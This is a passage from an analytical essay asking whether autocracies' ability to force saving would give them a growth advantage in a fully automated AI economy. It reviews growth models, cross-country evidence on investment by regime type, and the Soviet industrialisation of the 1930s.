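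Extra saving makes surprisingly little difference at this stage. With a half-year delay, energy production first doubles after 5.3 years if the country saves 30% of output, 4.3 years if it saves 50%, and 4.1 years at the highest rates Binder tries. Above about 70%, saving more brings no further gain, because industry cannot expand its capacity to make capital goods any faster. The difference is larger by the time production quadruples, which takes 8.5 years at 30%, 6.6 at 50%, and 6.0 at the highest rates. At that point, a democracy that saved half its output would be about seven months behind an autocracy saving at the highest rates, and one that saved 30% would be two and a half years behind.

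Binder's planner cannot cut consumption below its current level, so the model leaves out a government willing to make its people poorer. Such a government might gain something by diverting household electricity to factories. It would gain less from closing restaurants, because most of what consumers buy comes from industries that cannot make capital goods. Binder finds that even postponing purchases of durable goods, such as cars, makes a negligible difference.

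Directing investment to the right industries may matter more than raising the total, at least in the early years. The Soviet planner Grigory Feldman built a growth model around this idea in 1928. But a market economy can also redirect investment, since the price of machine tools would rise sharply and investors would outbid other buyers for them. A country that already made a lot of machinery and metal would have a head start under any regime.

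Rapid growth may not even require a whole country to save. Binder also considers a group of investors who build a self-contained robot economy inside the ordinary one and reinvest everything it makes. If they receive a steady share f of national output Y from outside, their capital after t years is

K = (fY/r)(e^(rt) − 1).

More outside money makes total output double sooner but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. With 13% of American output, roughly what the country now puts into physical capital, the investors would double total output in about five years, compared with about twelve if they had 0.1%. A democracy could therefore match an autocracy's eventual growth rate even if most of its households saved nothing, as long as it let robot owners keep reinvesting.

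### Two other estimates

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar starting speed by rougher methods. American manufacturing produces value each year equal to about half its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to about one year because AI would run the factories better. For their second estimate, they assume a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But new robots eventually need new factories. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a doubling time of about a year. They thank Binder for suggesting the first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series, so their agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

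They also expect growth to speed up, because in many industries costs fall as cumulative production rises. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. A country that saved more would get through those doublings sooner and so reach faster growth before its rivals, unless they could copy what it had learned.

Before robots take over physical work, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers, perhaps using phones or other sensors to watch them and give instructions. They guess that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold with little new capital. They note that people might lose some of their freedom, which suggests that autocracies could have another advantage, unrelated to saving.

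In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, investment in computing lets AI take over more and more tasks. Once AI can do them all, the economy gradually comes to behave like an AK economy. A benevolent planner sets savings to benefit a typical household, so any investment boom in the model happens without a dictator.

The model also makes hurried investment expensive. Adding I units to an ordinary capital stock of K costs

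I + aI²/(2K),

where a measures how hard it is to build quickly. This reduces the benefit of forced saving, because the higher saver pays more for each machine. For illustration, take r = 0.59, 10% depreciation and a = 1 year. The gap in growth between saving all of gross output and saving half of it falls from 0.35 to 0.24. *GATE* assumes that costs rise even more steeply for computing, partly because a new chip factory typically takes around two years to start production.

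Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best choice for the planner in *GATE* would still have been to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. In the model, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. When they add cautious investors, firms that capture only part of the benefit of their research and workers who cannot change jobs, growth is still 12% at 40% automation. They consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI warns users not to treat the model's results as Epoch AI's predictions.

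Actual spending in 2025 was far below $25 trillion. Epoch AI calculated that investing even 10% of world output in computing would be a roughly fifty-fold increase. Either *GATE* overstates the returns, or real investors save much less than an ideal planner would. The second explanation would strengthen the case for coercion, because a state could force investment to a level that markets would never reach. Potlogea and Ho cannot say which explanation accounts for most of the gap.

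### Why many economists expect much slower growth

Most economists forecast much slower growth. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American output by less than 2% over ten years. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a more optimistic forecast, in which AI makes office and other cognitive workers 30% more productive. This raises output by 18% over a decade and adds one percentage point to growth after that. The podcast episode *Techno prophets try macroeconomics* describes its hosts' shock at *GATE*'s figure for 2027.

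The historical record favours sceptics of explosive growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate on the subject, the sceptic points out that earlier transformative technologies did not produce it. He also notes that a sudden influx of intelligence did not cause the Asian tigers' rapid catch-up growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* adds that keeping a leading economy growing at even 3% a year takes enormous effort, and that producing thirty times as much with the resources now in use would require more of them than the world has.

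Binder replies that anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen. That seems right about Acemoglu and the optimists, since people still do most of the work in both their forecasts. It doesn't answer the point about resources, which would also apply to robots. Binder accepts that oil would run short before the economy had grown fivefold, but he expects solar and nuclear power to replace it, which would slow growth.

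Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on an online forum objected that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. The von Neumann rate is the maximum rate at which an economy can grow with a given set of production methods, assuming it can reproduce its whole supply chain at home. A state cut off from advanced chips could grow much more slowly than this, however much it saved. Better methods would raise the maximum. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a maximum rate of 1.15, which would rise to about 1.5 if energy were free.

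Coercion could matter just as much if growth were slower. Suppose full automation happens but the von Neumann rate is only 0.15. With η = 1.5 and a 10% discount rate, people in a democracy would choose to save just 22% of net output, and the economy would grow at 3.3% a year. An autocracy that forced them to save 90% would grow at 13.5%, four times as fast. If people discounted the future at 2% instead, they would choose to save 58%, and the democracy would grow at nearly 9%. Coercion therefore adds most, relative to voluntary saving, when returns are only moderately high and people care little about the future or doubt they will live to see it.

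## Whether autocracies save and invest more than democracies

A government with the power to force saving may not use it, so Premise 1 holds only if autocracies actually invest a larger share of output than democracies. Political scientists have equally good reasons to expect this and to expect the opposite. Cross-country data may not settle the question, because autocrats compile some of the data and have an interest in falsifying it.

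### Why a ruler might invest more

The oldest reason to expect autocracies to save and invest more, given by Galenson and de Schweinitz, is that voters want to consume now. By the 1970s, this argument had become advice. *Democracy and Development* (Przeworski, Alvarez and colleagues, 2000) quotes Samuel Huntington and Joan Nelson's view that "political participation must be held down, at least temporarily" for the sake of growth.

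*Regimes and industrialization*, by the political scientists John Gerring, Haakon Gjerløw and Carl Henrik Knutsen, gives three more reasons, none of which depends on voters being impatient.

An autocrat needs the support of a fairly small group, such as generals, factory owners and leading families. Cheap loans, tariffs and subsidies for industry are a good way to win it, because a few firms get large benefits while everyone else shares the cost. An elected leader needs millions of supporters and gains more support by providing schools and clinics.

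Autocrats also worry more about war and rebellion. They are more likely to lose power if they lose a war, and more likely to have unsettled borders. Railways and steelworks help with both war and rebellion. Prussia's double-track railways to its border let it assemble an army corps three to seven times faster than France could in the war of 1870.

Finally, an autocrat can use force. He can clear farmers off a dam site without years of court cases, and he can ban the unions that would push up wages. Gerring and his co-authors point out that this also affects which projects politicians attempt, since an elected government that expects a long fight over a dam may never propose it.

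Only some of these policies affect the saving rate. A ruler who prefers steelworks to schools changes what the country builds but may not save any more than a democracy would. Holding down wages does raise saving if firms reinvest the extra profit. Seizing land makes each factory cheaper for its owner, so the same saving pays for more factories.

### Why a ruler might loot instead

The economist Mancur Olson thought self-interest could explain both the autocrats who build and the ones who steal. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry and moves on, so nobody in his path has a reason to produce more than they can hide. A stationary bandit settles down and takes a regular share in tax. He wants his victims to be productive, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and may build roads.

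He still takes a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that taking a share t of output in tax shrinks output from 1 to 1 − t. The ruler collects t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2, so he takes half of an economy that he has shrunk by half. Now suppose that a majority of voters sets the tax and keeps the revenue, but also earns 40% of private income. It receives

t(1 − t) + 0.4(1 − t)²,

which is largest at t = 1/6. The majority taxes less because the tax also hurts its own earnings, and output falls by only a sixth.

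Whether a ruler seizes private capital depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a machine worth 100 yields him 8 a year in tax. If he has a 4% chance of losing power each year, he can expect to collect about 8/0.04 = 200 in tax (ignoring wear and discounting), so he leaves the machine alone. If the chance is 20%, he can expect only 40, and he does better by seizing the machine and selling it. An insecure dictator therefore has the same incentive to seize capital as a roving bandit, even though he is settled in one place.

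People save less when they fear their property will be seized. The Ramsey rule gives a rough estimate of how much less if we treat a 5% yearly risk of losing everything as 5 percentage points off the return. In the earlier example, people saved 22% of net output at a return of 15%, and this risk would stop them saving at all. At a return of 59%, it would lower their saving only from about 55% to 50% of net output. Insecure property has been a serious weakness of many autocracies, but it would matter less if returns were very high.

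A ruler may have other reasons to limit investment. New roads help rebels as well as tax collectors, and an educated population is harder to govern by force. Not every democracy protects property well, either. Przeworski and Limongi found that everyone seemed to agree that secure property rights help growth, but that people disagreed about which kind of regime protects them better.

### Two centuries of industry

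Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen tested their argument with four measures of industrialisation: rail freight, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and manufacturing's share of output. Some of these measures go back to 1816.

They expected a country's political history to matter as well as its current regime, so their measure of democracy is a running total. Each year they add the country's score d on an index of democracy from 0 to 1, and the old total loses 1% of its value:

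D(t) = 0.99·D(t − 1) + d(t).

They then estimate how this total relates to industry five years later, allowing for income and population. The model has a constant for each country, which removes the effect of anything about the country that never changes, such as its coal deposits, and a constant for each year, which removes the effect of worldwide changes, such as a new kind of engine. With these "fixed effects", the estimate comes from differences in how much countries' democratic records changed.

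The paper illustrates its results with two similar hypothetical countries that have always been harsh autocracies. One becomes about as democratic as Britain was in the 1950s and remains so for ten years. The model predicts that fifteen years after the transition, the country that stayed autocratic will carry about 49% more rail freight than the other, and manufacturing's share of its output will be about 3 percentage points higher. It is also predicted to produce 24% more steel, but this result is not statistically significant.

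These numbers are less exact than they look. The rail estimate is a difference in logarithms, and converting it gives a gap of about 65%. The energy consumption result is the strongest statistically, and the same conversion implies that the autocracy would use about 2.7 times as much energy as the democracy. It is hard to believe that ten years of elections would cause so large a gap between two countries with the same income and population. The estimate probably also reflects gradual trends that differ between countries, which fixed effects cannot remove.

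Adding each country's past level of industry to the model should reduce this problem. When Gerring and his co-authors do so, the results for energy and manufacturing hold and the steel result becomes significant, but the rail result loses significance. The direction of the effect also holds in other checks. Leaving out countries with a socialist legal tradition changes little, and the results do not depend on any single country. So the pattern does not depend on a few famous cases, which is one way premise 1 could have failed.

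But none of the four measures is a saving or investment rate. A country can have a large manufacturing sector because it saves a lot, because it directs ordinary amounts of saving to industry, or because its wages are low. *Regimes and industrialization* gives some support to the last two explanations, since it finds that labourers earn higher real wages in democracies and that democratic governments spend a larger share of output. If autocratic governments build more industry while spending less overall, they must either put more of their budgets into it or get it built more cheaply.

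The paper also stresses that more industry doesn't imply faster income growth. Many industrial policies fail, some projects are expensive and useless, and democracies may do better at other things that matter for growth.

This caveat might matter less in an automated economy, because an autocracy that had built more steelworks than was good for its people would already be closer to the mix of industries in Binder's fastest-growing economy. But a head start of 3 percentage points of output is small, since machinery's share alone would have to rise by 16 points.

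### Saving and investment rates

Two older studies come closer to supporting premise 1. According to Gerring and colleagues, *Democracy and Development* and a 2001 paper by José Tavares and Romain Wacziarg show that autocracies save more on average and depend more on physical capital for growth, though the results are "not entirely robust".

*Democracy and Development* covers 1950 to 1990. Wikisum's anonymous reading notes on the book report that neither kind of regime was better at producing growth in poor countries, but democracies grew faster in richer ones. They describe higher birth rates under dictatorships, even at the same level of development, as the book's strongest finding. A growing workforce raises total output without making anyone richer, and it would not raise output at all if machines did all the work.

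Tavares and Wacziarg (2001), in *How Democracy Affects Growth*, estimated how democracy affects growth through several factors, then added up the effects. Democracy helped growth by increasing human capital (workers' education and skills) but hurt it by slowing the accumulation of physical capital. They found weaker evidence that democracy also helped growth by reducing inequality and hurt it by raising government consumption. The total effect on growth was moderately negative.

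For an automated economy, democracy's separate effects on growth matter more than their total. Education would do little for output if machines did all the work, so democracies would lose their main advantage while still investing less in physical capital, which is their main disadvantage. If Tavares and Wacziarg are right, full automation would make democracy worse for growth than it has been so far. I think this is the best argument from cross-country data that autocracies would have an advantage in automated growth.

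However, their method compares one country with another, which can mislead because countries differ in history and culture in ways that affect both their politics and their growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) avoids much of this problem by following 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimating what changes when a country becomes a democracy or stops being one. It counts 122 democratisations and 71 reversals.

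In their basic figures, autocracies invested 22% of output on average and democracies 23%. The democracies were about four times as rich, however, so these averages don't compare countries at similar incomes. The democracies also made more use of taxation, the most common way to force saving, collecting an average of 20% of output in tax against 15% in the autocracies.

Acemoglu and his co-authors follow countries over time and find that democracy raises the investment rate by about 9% in the long run, so a country that had invested 22% of its output would invest about 24%. The estimate is fairly reliable, with a standard error of about 4. A second method gives 8%, but with a standard error of 11, so the true effect could be negative. A third gives 25%. None of these estimates supports the claim that democracy reduces investment, though the evidence for an increase is much weaker than their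 evidence on income.

Even if autocracies save more, democracies could invest as much by borrowing abroad. *Democracy and Capital Inflows* (Eberhardt, Lim and Presbitero, 2025) finds that becoming a democracy raises gross capital inflows by 40–50% within two decades, and foreign direct investment by 60–95%. Because these figures are gross, a new democracy's net borrowing may not rise if its residents also buy more assets abroad. But the finding suggests that foreigners trust democracies with their money, which would make up for some of the missing saving at home.

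Foreign capital would help a democracy less in a worldwide race to automate, because other governments might forbid their investors from building factories for a rival. The democracy would then need to borrow from its allies or rely on its own savers.

### Incomes after democratisation

In their best-known result, Acemoglu and his co-authors estimate that a country that becomes a democracy has about 20% higher income per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have had, which means growing about 0.7 percentage points faster each year. Countries tend to become democracies after an economic slump, so a simple comparison can mistake the effects of the slump for the effects of democracy. To avoid this, they control for output in each of the previous four years.

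Something other than the slump could still cause both democracy and growth. To check, they use the fact that democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, as neighbours copy one another. A wave abroad can push a country towards democracy for reasons that have little to do with its own economic prospects. This method gives a gain of about 25%.

Investment accounts for little of democracy's effect on income. In Solow's model with a capital share of one third, a 9% higher investment rate raises income by less than 5%. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that democratisation leads to more schooling, lower child mortality, more economic reform and perhaps less unrest, but they find no effect on total factor productivity. Some of the income gain comes from healthier and better-educated workers, and full automation would remove that part. Democratisation that raised a country's growth in 1990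 would therefore not necessarily raise it in an economy without workers.

Acemoglu and his co-authors found that democracy's effect on growth did not depend on how rich a country was. Sima and Huang's *Is Democracy Good for Growth* (2018) uses data from the same period but finds that countries that democratised at a low level of development tended to end up with weak institutions and slow growth. This disagreement matters little for a contest among the richest countries.

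*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) presents a more relevant challenge. It applies the same general approach to about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 but separates out hybrid regimes, which mix features of democracy and autocracy. It finds that hybrid regimes have about 20% lower income per person than either democracies or full autocracies. If this is right, part of the apparent benefit of democracy may come from leaving hybrid rule, and full autocracy would not lower a country's income relative to democracy.

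In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) instead divide autocracies by whether a single leader holds most of the power or a party or other institution constrains him. Using eight sets of output figures, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personal rule, they find that whenever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, personalist regimes account for most of the gap. Autocracies with stronger institutions grow about as fast as democracies. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago notes that whether any penalty appears depends on the measure of personal rule.

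Olson's argument fits this result well. Low private investment is a likely cause of the penalty, along with poor public services and conflict. A ruling party with its own rules can restrain a leader who wants to seize a member's factory, so members risk less by building one. Gerring and his co-authors looked for a similar split in their industry data and found no clear pattern, but they call that analysis preliminary.

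### Official figures and night lights

All these comparisons rely at least partly on figures that governments report about themselves. Governments everywhere like to report good news, but an autocrat has no free press or independent legislature to contradict him.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez 2022) uses satellite records of light at night to measure how much governments exaggerate economic growth. Places generally become brighter at night as their economies grow, and satellites record this light independently of official reports. The paper compares the growth of this light with official economic growth. It covers 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

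Suppose that in democracies, which he treats as honest, light growing by 1% goes with output growing by ε%. If an autocracy's economy relates to light in the same way but its government inflates growth by a fraction θ, then

reported growth = (1 + θ) × ε × growth in light.

By comparing the two kinds of regime, Martínez estimates that θ is about 0.35, which means an autocracy whose economy actually grows by 2% reports growth of 2.7%. Magee and Doces used the same kind of satellite data in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* (2015) and estimated that dictatorships overstate their annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

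The method would fail if growth in autocracies produced less light, perhaps because they build more heavy industry. Martínez finds that differences in economic structure and development do not explain the gap. The gap is also larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face weaker constraints on doing so, which is hard to explain if governments report growth honestly.

In *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), an interview for the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez explains that autocracies inflate their figures for public investment and government consumption but avoid inflating trade figures, which other countries can check. This is his most important finding for premise 1, because it means cross-country data on investment could make autocracies look better at investing than they are.

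The distortion could be large. Suppose an autocracy reports growth of 7% a year for twenty years when its economy actually grows 5.2% a year. By the end, its reported output is about 40% too high. If it really invests 25% of its output, and half of the imaginary output is recorded as public investment, its reported investment rate will be about 32%. Its saving rate will also look too high, because output that nobody consumes is recorded as saved. The share of one half is invented, and statisticians sometimes revise old figures, so this example shows only how the error could build up.

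Some of the missing light could reflect wasteful investment rather than false statistics. National accounts record a public project at its cost, so an empty airport adds as much to investment as a busy one built at the same cost, but it does nothing to brighten the towns around it. Such waste would be a problem for premise 3 but not for premise 1.

Correcting the figures would strengthen the findings of Acemoglu and his co-authors. A country that stops exaggerating its growth when it becomes a democracy will seem to slow down, so official statistics would understate any real gain in growth or investment. Martínez's adjustment also raises the number of democracies among the twenty fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013 from five to ten.

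### The range within each kind of regime

Investment rates vary widely around these averages, particularly among autocracies. In the data that Acemoglu and his co-authors use, the standard deviation of the investment rate is 10 percentage points for autocracies and 7 for democracies. The rates roughly follow a bell curve. If they did so exactly, a randomly chosen autocracy would invest more than a randomly chosen democracy 47% of the time, so knowing a country's regime would barely help predict how much it invested.

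Saving rates in autocracies and democracies also overlap today. Among autocracies, China saves more than 40% of its output, while Egypt saves less than a fifth. Among democracies, Norway and South Korea save around a third or more, while the United States saves less than a fifth. Norway does it partly by putting the state's oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, an arrangement that successive elected governments have kept. Oil also explains much of the saving in the Gulf monarchies, which can save a large share of their income without making their citizens consume less, so their high rates are poor evidence that autocrats are good at holding down consumption.

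Autocracies and democracies differ more at the extremes. On the same bell curve, about 3.6% of autocracies would invest over 40% of their output, compared with 0.8% of democracies. About 11% of autocracies would also invest less than 10% of their output, compared with 3% of democracies. Some of the difference at the top may come from invented statistics.

These extremes matter because only a few countries have the technology and industry to compete in automated growth. The claim about autocracies requires at least one large, technically advanced autocracy that can sustain an investment rate its democratic rivals would not choose, even if autocracies don't save much on average. The cross-country evidence suggests that such a country would be unusual even among autocracies.

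## What forced saving bought in the Soviet Union, 1928 to 1940

The Soviet Union of the 1930s was one of these unusual autocracies. On the usual Western estimates, it raised investment from about an eighth of its output in 1928 to about a quarter in 1937, mostly by force. It also had enough surplus farm workers to staff new factories for decades, so it is probably the closest historical case to capital-driven growth.

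### Preobrazhensky and Bukharin

The Soviet economy was still recovering from revolution and civil war when the argument about saving began. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, put output per person in 1921 at 63% below its 1913 level. Under the New Economic Policy (NEP), which began that year, peasants could sell their produce on the market while the state kept large-scale industry. Output grew quickly, but by 1928 output per person was slightly below its 1913 level.

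Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, an economist allied with Trotsky, asked how a socialist state with little industry could pay to build more. Marx had argued that the first capitalists got their starting capital from outside capitalism, for instance through conquest. Preobrazhensky thought the Soviet state would have to do something similar. His *On the Economics of Industrialization* defines "primary socialist accumulation" as the state gathering resources from outside the state-run economy, which in a mostly peasant country meant taking them mainly from peasants.

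Stalin's main method was to charge peasants more for manufactured goods and pay them less for food, which the state could do because it made most of those goods. If the price of a plough rose from two sacks of grain to three, the state gained a sack to feed construction workers without sending anyone to collect it.

Nikolai Bukharin, the leading defender of the NEP, objected that peasants could respond by eating more of their grain or sowing less. They would also buy less from the state's factories. His *Notes of an Economist at the Beginning of a New Economic Year* (1928) argued that taking as much as possible from the peasants each year would not make industry grow fastest over time. Olson's bandit faces the same limit if he sets his tax too high.

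In the winter of 1927–28 the state paid so little for grain that peasants held it back. Stalin, who had sided with Bukharin until then, sent officials to seize it. In his 1928 speech *Industrialization of the Country and Right Deviation*, he argued that fast industrial growth required the maximum investment in industry, even if this strained every plan and budget. Stalin's police shot Preobrazhensky in 1937 and Bukharin in 1938.

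### Feldman's model

The planner Feldman calculated how fast industry could grow. Feldman (1928), in *National Income and Its Growth*, divided the country's capital into K_u, which produces new capital, and K_p, which produces consumer goods. Suppose each unit of K_u produces S_u units of new capital a year. For both kinds of capital to grow at the same rate T, the year's new capital must equal T times the total stock:

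S_u·K_u = T(K_u + K_p).

Rearranging gives

T = S_u·K_u/(K_u + K_p).

In one of Feldman's examples, S_u is 0.485. A country with one unit of machine-making capital for every five units of consumer-goods capital grows at 8.1% a year. To grow at 16.2%, it needs one unit for every two. Its growth rate can never exceed S_u, or 48.5% a year, and it could reach that limit only by making no consumer goods.

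A country cannot change this ratio quickly because, as Feldman pointed out, a weaving loom cannot be used to build a rolling mill. Planners can only decide where the new machines go. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), a set of teaching notes, provides numbers for an example. Each year, a unit of machine-making capital produces 0.25 units of new capital, and a unit of consumer-goods capital produces 0.33 units of consumer goods. Nothing wears out. The country starts with 20 units of machine-making capital and 80 of consumer-goods capital.

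If planners put 20% of new machines back into machine-making, the whole economy grows at 5% a year. If they raise the share to 70%, machine-making grows at 17.5% a year. Consumption never falls, but after eight years it is 13% lower than it would have been at the 20% share. It catches up in year 15, and total consumption since the start catches up in year 20. Germany invaded the Soviet Union thirteen years after the first five-year plan began, so on these numbers the gain would have come too late for many of the people who had consumed less to make it possible.

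The investment rate also changes gradually, rising in this example from 16% of output to 40% in ten years, even though consumption grows the whole time. A government can therefore force saving by holding back the rise in living standards, without making anyone poorer than before.

Feldman assumed an unlimited supply of workers, so reinvestment raises growth permanently in his model but not in Solow's. He still thought the first step was to use existing equipment more fully, for instance by running more shifts.

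### How the state took the resources

Stalin's measures were much more coercive than Preobrazhensky's price policy. From late 1929, officials pushed peasant households into collective farms, which had to deliver set amounts of produce at prices the state chose. Peasants who resisted, or who owned more than their neighbours, risked deportation as "kulaks". Zhuravskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that the state deported about 2.3 million of them in the 1930s.

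The state used the turnover tax to raise money for investment from grain it bought cheaply. Suppose it paid a collective farm 20 roubles for some grain, spent 20 on milling and baking, and sold the bread for 100. It would keep the other 60 as tax, which it could spend on steelworks.

City workers suffered too. The state rationed bread and other basic goods until the middle of the decade and pressed workers to spend several weeks' wages a year on government bonds. Prices also rose faster than pay in most industrial jobs. In 1940 the government made it a crime to change jobs without permission and punished absence from work with compulsory labour at reduced pay.

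The state also used prisoners to build canals and work mines in places where few people would have gone willingly. Zhuravskaya and colleagues estimate that it imposed about 19 million prison terms between 1922 and 1952, including those of ordinary criminals and repeat prisoners. Nearly 1.6 million prisoners died in the camps from 1930 to 1953. Prison labour was more capital mobilisation than saving, since the state decided where prisoners worked as well as how little they consumed.

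### Whether the countryside paid

In 1969 the Soviet economist A. A. Barsov found that collectivisation did not increase the surplus that farming supplied to industry during the first five-year plan. He measured this surplus as everything farming sold to industry minus everything it bought from industry, both in constant prices. His finding undermined the view that a large contribution from farming had made rapid industrialisation possible, which Soviet and Western scholars had generally assumed, as Millar noted in *Mass Collectivization and the Contribution of Soviet Agriculture* (1974).

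Collectivisation destroyed part of what the state meant to take. Peasants slaughtered much of their livestock instead of handing it over, so they had fewer animals to sell, and industry had to supply tractors to replace the horses. Food became so scarce in the cities that prices rose sharply on the markets where collective farmers could still sell some produce freely. Although the state paid little for grain, farm goods on average became more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

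In 1975 the economist Michael Ellman examined the farm surplus using three sets of values: 1913 world market prices, 1928 Soviet prices, and Marxist values, which depend on the labour needed to make each good. According to Millar (1981), Ellman agreed that collectivisation did not increase the surplus on any of these measures, but still thought it had helped industry. Cities got more bread and potatoes, though less meat, and peasants fleeing the villages gave factories cheap labour.

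If Barsov and Ellman are right, the extra investment must have come mostly from other sources, such as falling real wages of city workers and the output of people who had previously done little useful work on farms. Peasants may still have contributed, because the surplus could have been large both before and after collectivisation.

In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, a summary of his 2003 book *Farm to Factory*, Allen accepts Barsov's finding about prices but argues that the countryside still paid, because farm prices would have risen even more without the turnover tax. If the state paid 20 roubles for grain that would have sold for 60 in a free market, then charged 100 for it, the state would collect 80 roubles, ignoring the cost of milling. Half would come from the city worker and half from the peasant, and Barsov's constant prices do not show the peasant's half.

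Allen also finds that an investment boom lowers peasants' incomes in a simulated collectivised economy but not in one that keeps the NEP. His reply is compatible with Barsov's finding, since peasants could lose income even if the flow of goods from the farms did not grow. Force let the state decide who got the food but did not get more out of the countryside on balance, so Bukharin was right about an important part of the argument.

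### Famine and living standards

Historians estimate that between 5 and 10.8 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Ukraine lost the most people, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population.

Allen calculates that the country had 2,022 calories of food per person per day in 1932, almost the same as the 2,030 in 1929, when there was no famine. He concludes that people starved because of how the state distributed food, not because the country had too little. But he also says the supply had reached 2,500 calories by the late 1920s. If that is the better comparison, the food supply had fallen by about a fifth. Government policy would still be to blame, because collectivisation had reduced the harvest and the state kept exporting grain during the famine.

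It is harder to say whether the survivors were better off by the end of the decade. In the early 1960s, Abram Bergson and Janet Chapman found that consumption per person fell and did not return to its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. Allen estimates instead that it rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s.

Allen agrees that real wages fell in most city jobs, but average consumption could still rise because so many people moved to the cities. Suppose a fifth of the population live in cities and consume 200 each, while the rest live in villages and consume 100 each. The average is 120. If consumption per person in the cities falls to 180 but the share of people living there doubles, the average rises to 132, though only the people who moved are better off.

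Allen's estimate depends partly on how much of the harvest was left for people to eat after other uses. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that Davies and co-authors criticised this calculation in 2018 and used Soviet household surveys instead. Work based on such surveys finds that people ate somewhat less. One estimate is that the farm population ate 20% fewer calories in 1937 than in the mid-1920s, while Allen estimates that the national supply rose to 2,900 a day. People also held increasing amounts of unspent cash in the late 1930s, which suggests that shops had too little to sell.

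The surveys are more direct evidence about food, so Allen's estimate of a one-quarter rise is probably too high. But he also cites figures showing that life expectancy rose by an estimated three years for men and five for women during the 1930s. Health care and education expanded, so the average person may have had more medical care and schooling without having more to eat.

### Allen's simulated alternatives

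Allen tries to separate the effect of investment from the effect of collectivisation. His model of the Soviet economy has fifty equations and builds on Feldman's. He varies the share of producer goods, such as steel and machinery, that goes back into making producer goods. In his accounts, this share was 7% in the 1920s and 23% by the mid-1930s. (It is not the investment rate, which also includes machines for making consumer goods.)

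He also varies how farms sell their produce and how factories hire. Under a hard budget, a factory stops hiring when another worker would add less to its output than the wage. Under a soft budget, the state covers the losses of factories that pursue output targets, so they keep hiring past that point.

The table shows the output that Allen's model predicts for 1939, in billions of 1937 roubles. Actual output was 200.9 in 1928 and 344.9 in 1939.

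| Farms and factories | 7% reinvested | 12% reinvested | 17% reinvested | 23% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective farms, soft budgets | 270.1 | 293.5 | 321.6 | 364.6 |
| NEP, soft budgets | 284.8 | 303.6 | 324.0 | 348.3 |
| Capitalist hiring, hard budgets | 240.6 | 252.8 | 268.6 | 290.3 |

In the model, raising the reinvested share from 7% to 23% under hard budgets increases output in 1939 by 21%. Soft budgets add another 20%, and collectivisation adds only 5%. Under the NEP with soft budgets, the higher share raises growth from about 3.2% to 5.1% a year. If the model is right, this is good evidence for the part of premise 2 that depends on spare labour.

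Collectivisation looks even less useful in the rest of the table. It lowers output at three of the four reinvestment rates and raises it only at the highest, where it speeds up the movement of peasants to factories. The gain there, 16 billion roubles, is smaller than the model's error, since the simulation with Soviet policies overshoots actual output by almost 20 billion. Allen calls collectivisation a human catastrophe with at most meagre economic returns.

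Allen's case for soft budgets depends on Russian farms having had many workers they didn't need. In the 1920s, North American farms in similar climates were about eight times as large as Russian ones and got similar yields with far fewer people. A worker who left a Russian farm for a factory could therefore add to factory output without reducing farm output much. A fully automated economy would have no idle workers to hire, so only the reinvestment part of his result would carry over to it.

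Reinvestment also doesn't require Stalin's methods. Allen's comparison is between two autocracies, since the NEP was the policy of a one-party state. But democratic India planned heavy industry in the 1950s using much the same model as Feldman's, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis had developed independently.

### Comparisons with the tsars and Japan

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, take a much less favorable view of Soviet growth. They ask what would have happened if the economy had continued on its pre-revolutionary path. They use a model with two sectors, farming and everything else, to measure the obstacles that keep workers and capital from moving to where they would produce more. They express each obstacle, which they call a "wedge", as the tax that would produce the same result in an otherwise free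 market. This lets them compare a planned economy, which has no market wages or interest rates, with a market one.

In 1928, farming employed 87% of Soviet workers but produced only 48% of output. If workers who moved became as productive as those already outside farming, shifting a tenth of the workforce out of farming would have raised output by 34%. This calculation makes growth look too easy because it leaves out the factories the new workers would have needed, but it shows why such an economy could grow quickly under many different policies.

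Cheremukhin and colleagues find that Soviet industrialisation worked mostly by removing the effects of monopoly in tsarist industry, where firms had kept production and hiring low to protect their profits. But productivity fell below the tsarist trend, by 10% in farming and 7% in manufacturing. On balance, output per person was about level with the tsarist trend by the end of the 1930s. A tsarist economy without the monopolies would have done significantly better. They also find no evidence that a "big push", in which many industries expand together and create customers for one another, was a major cause of Soviet growth.

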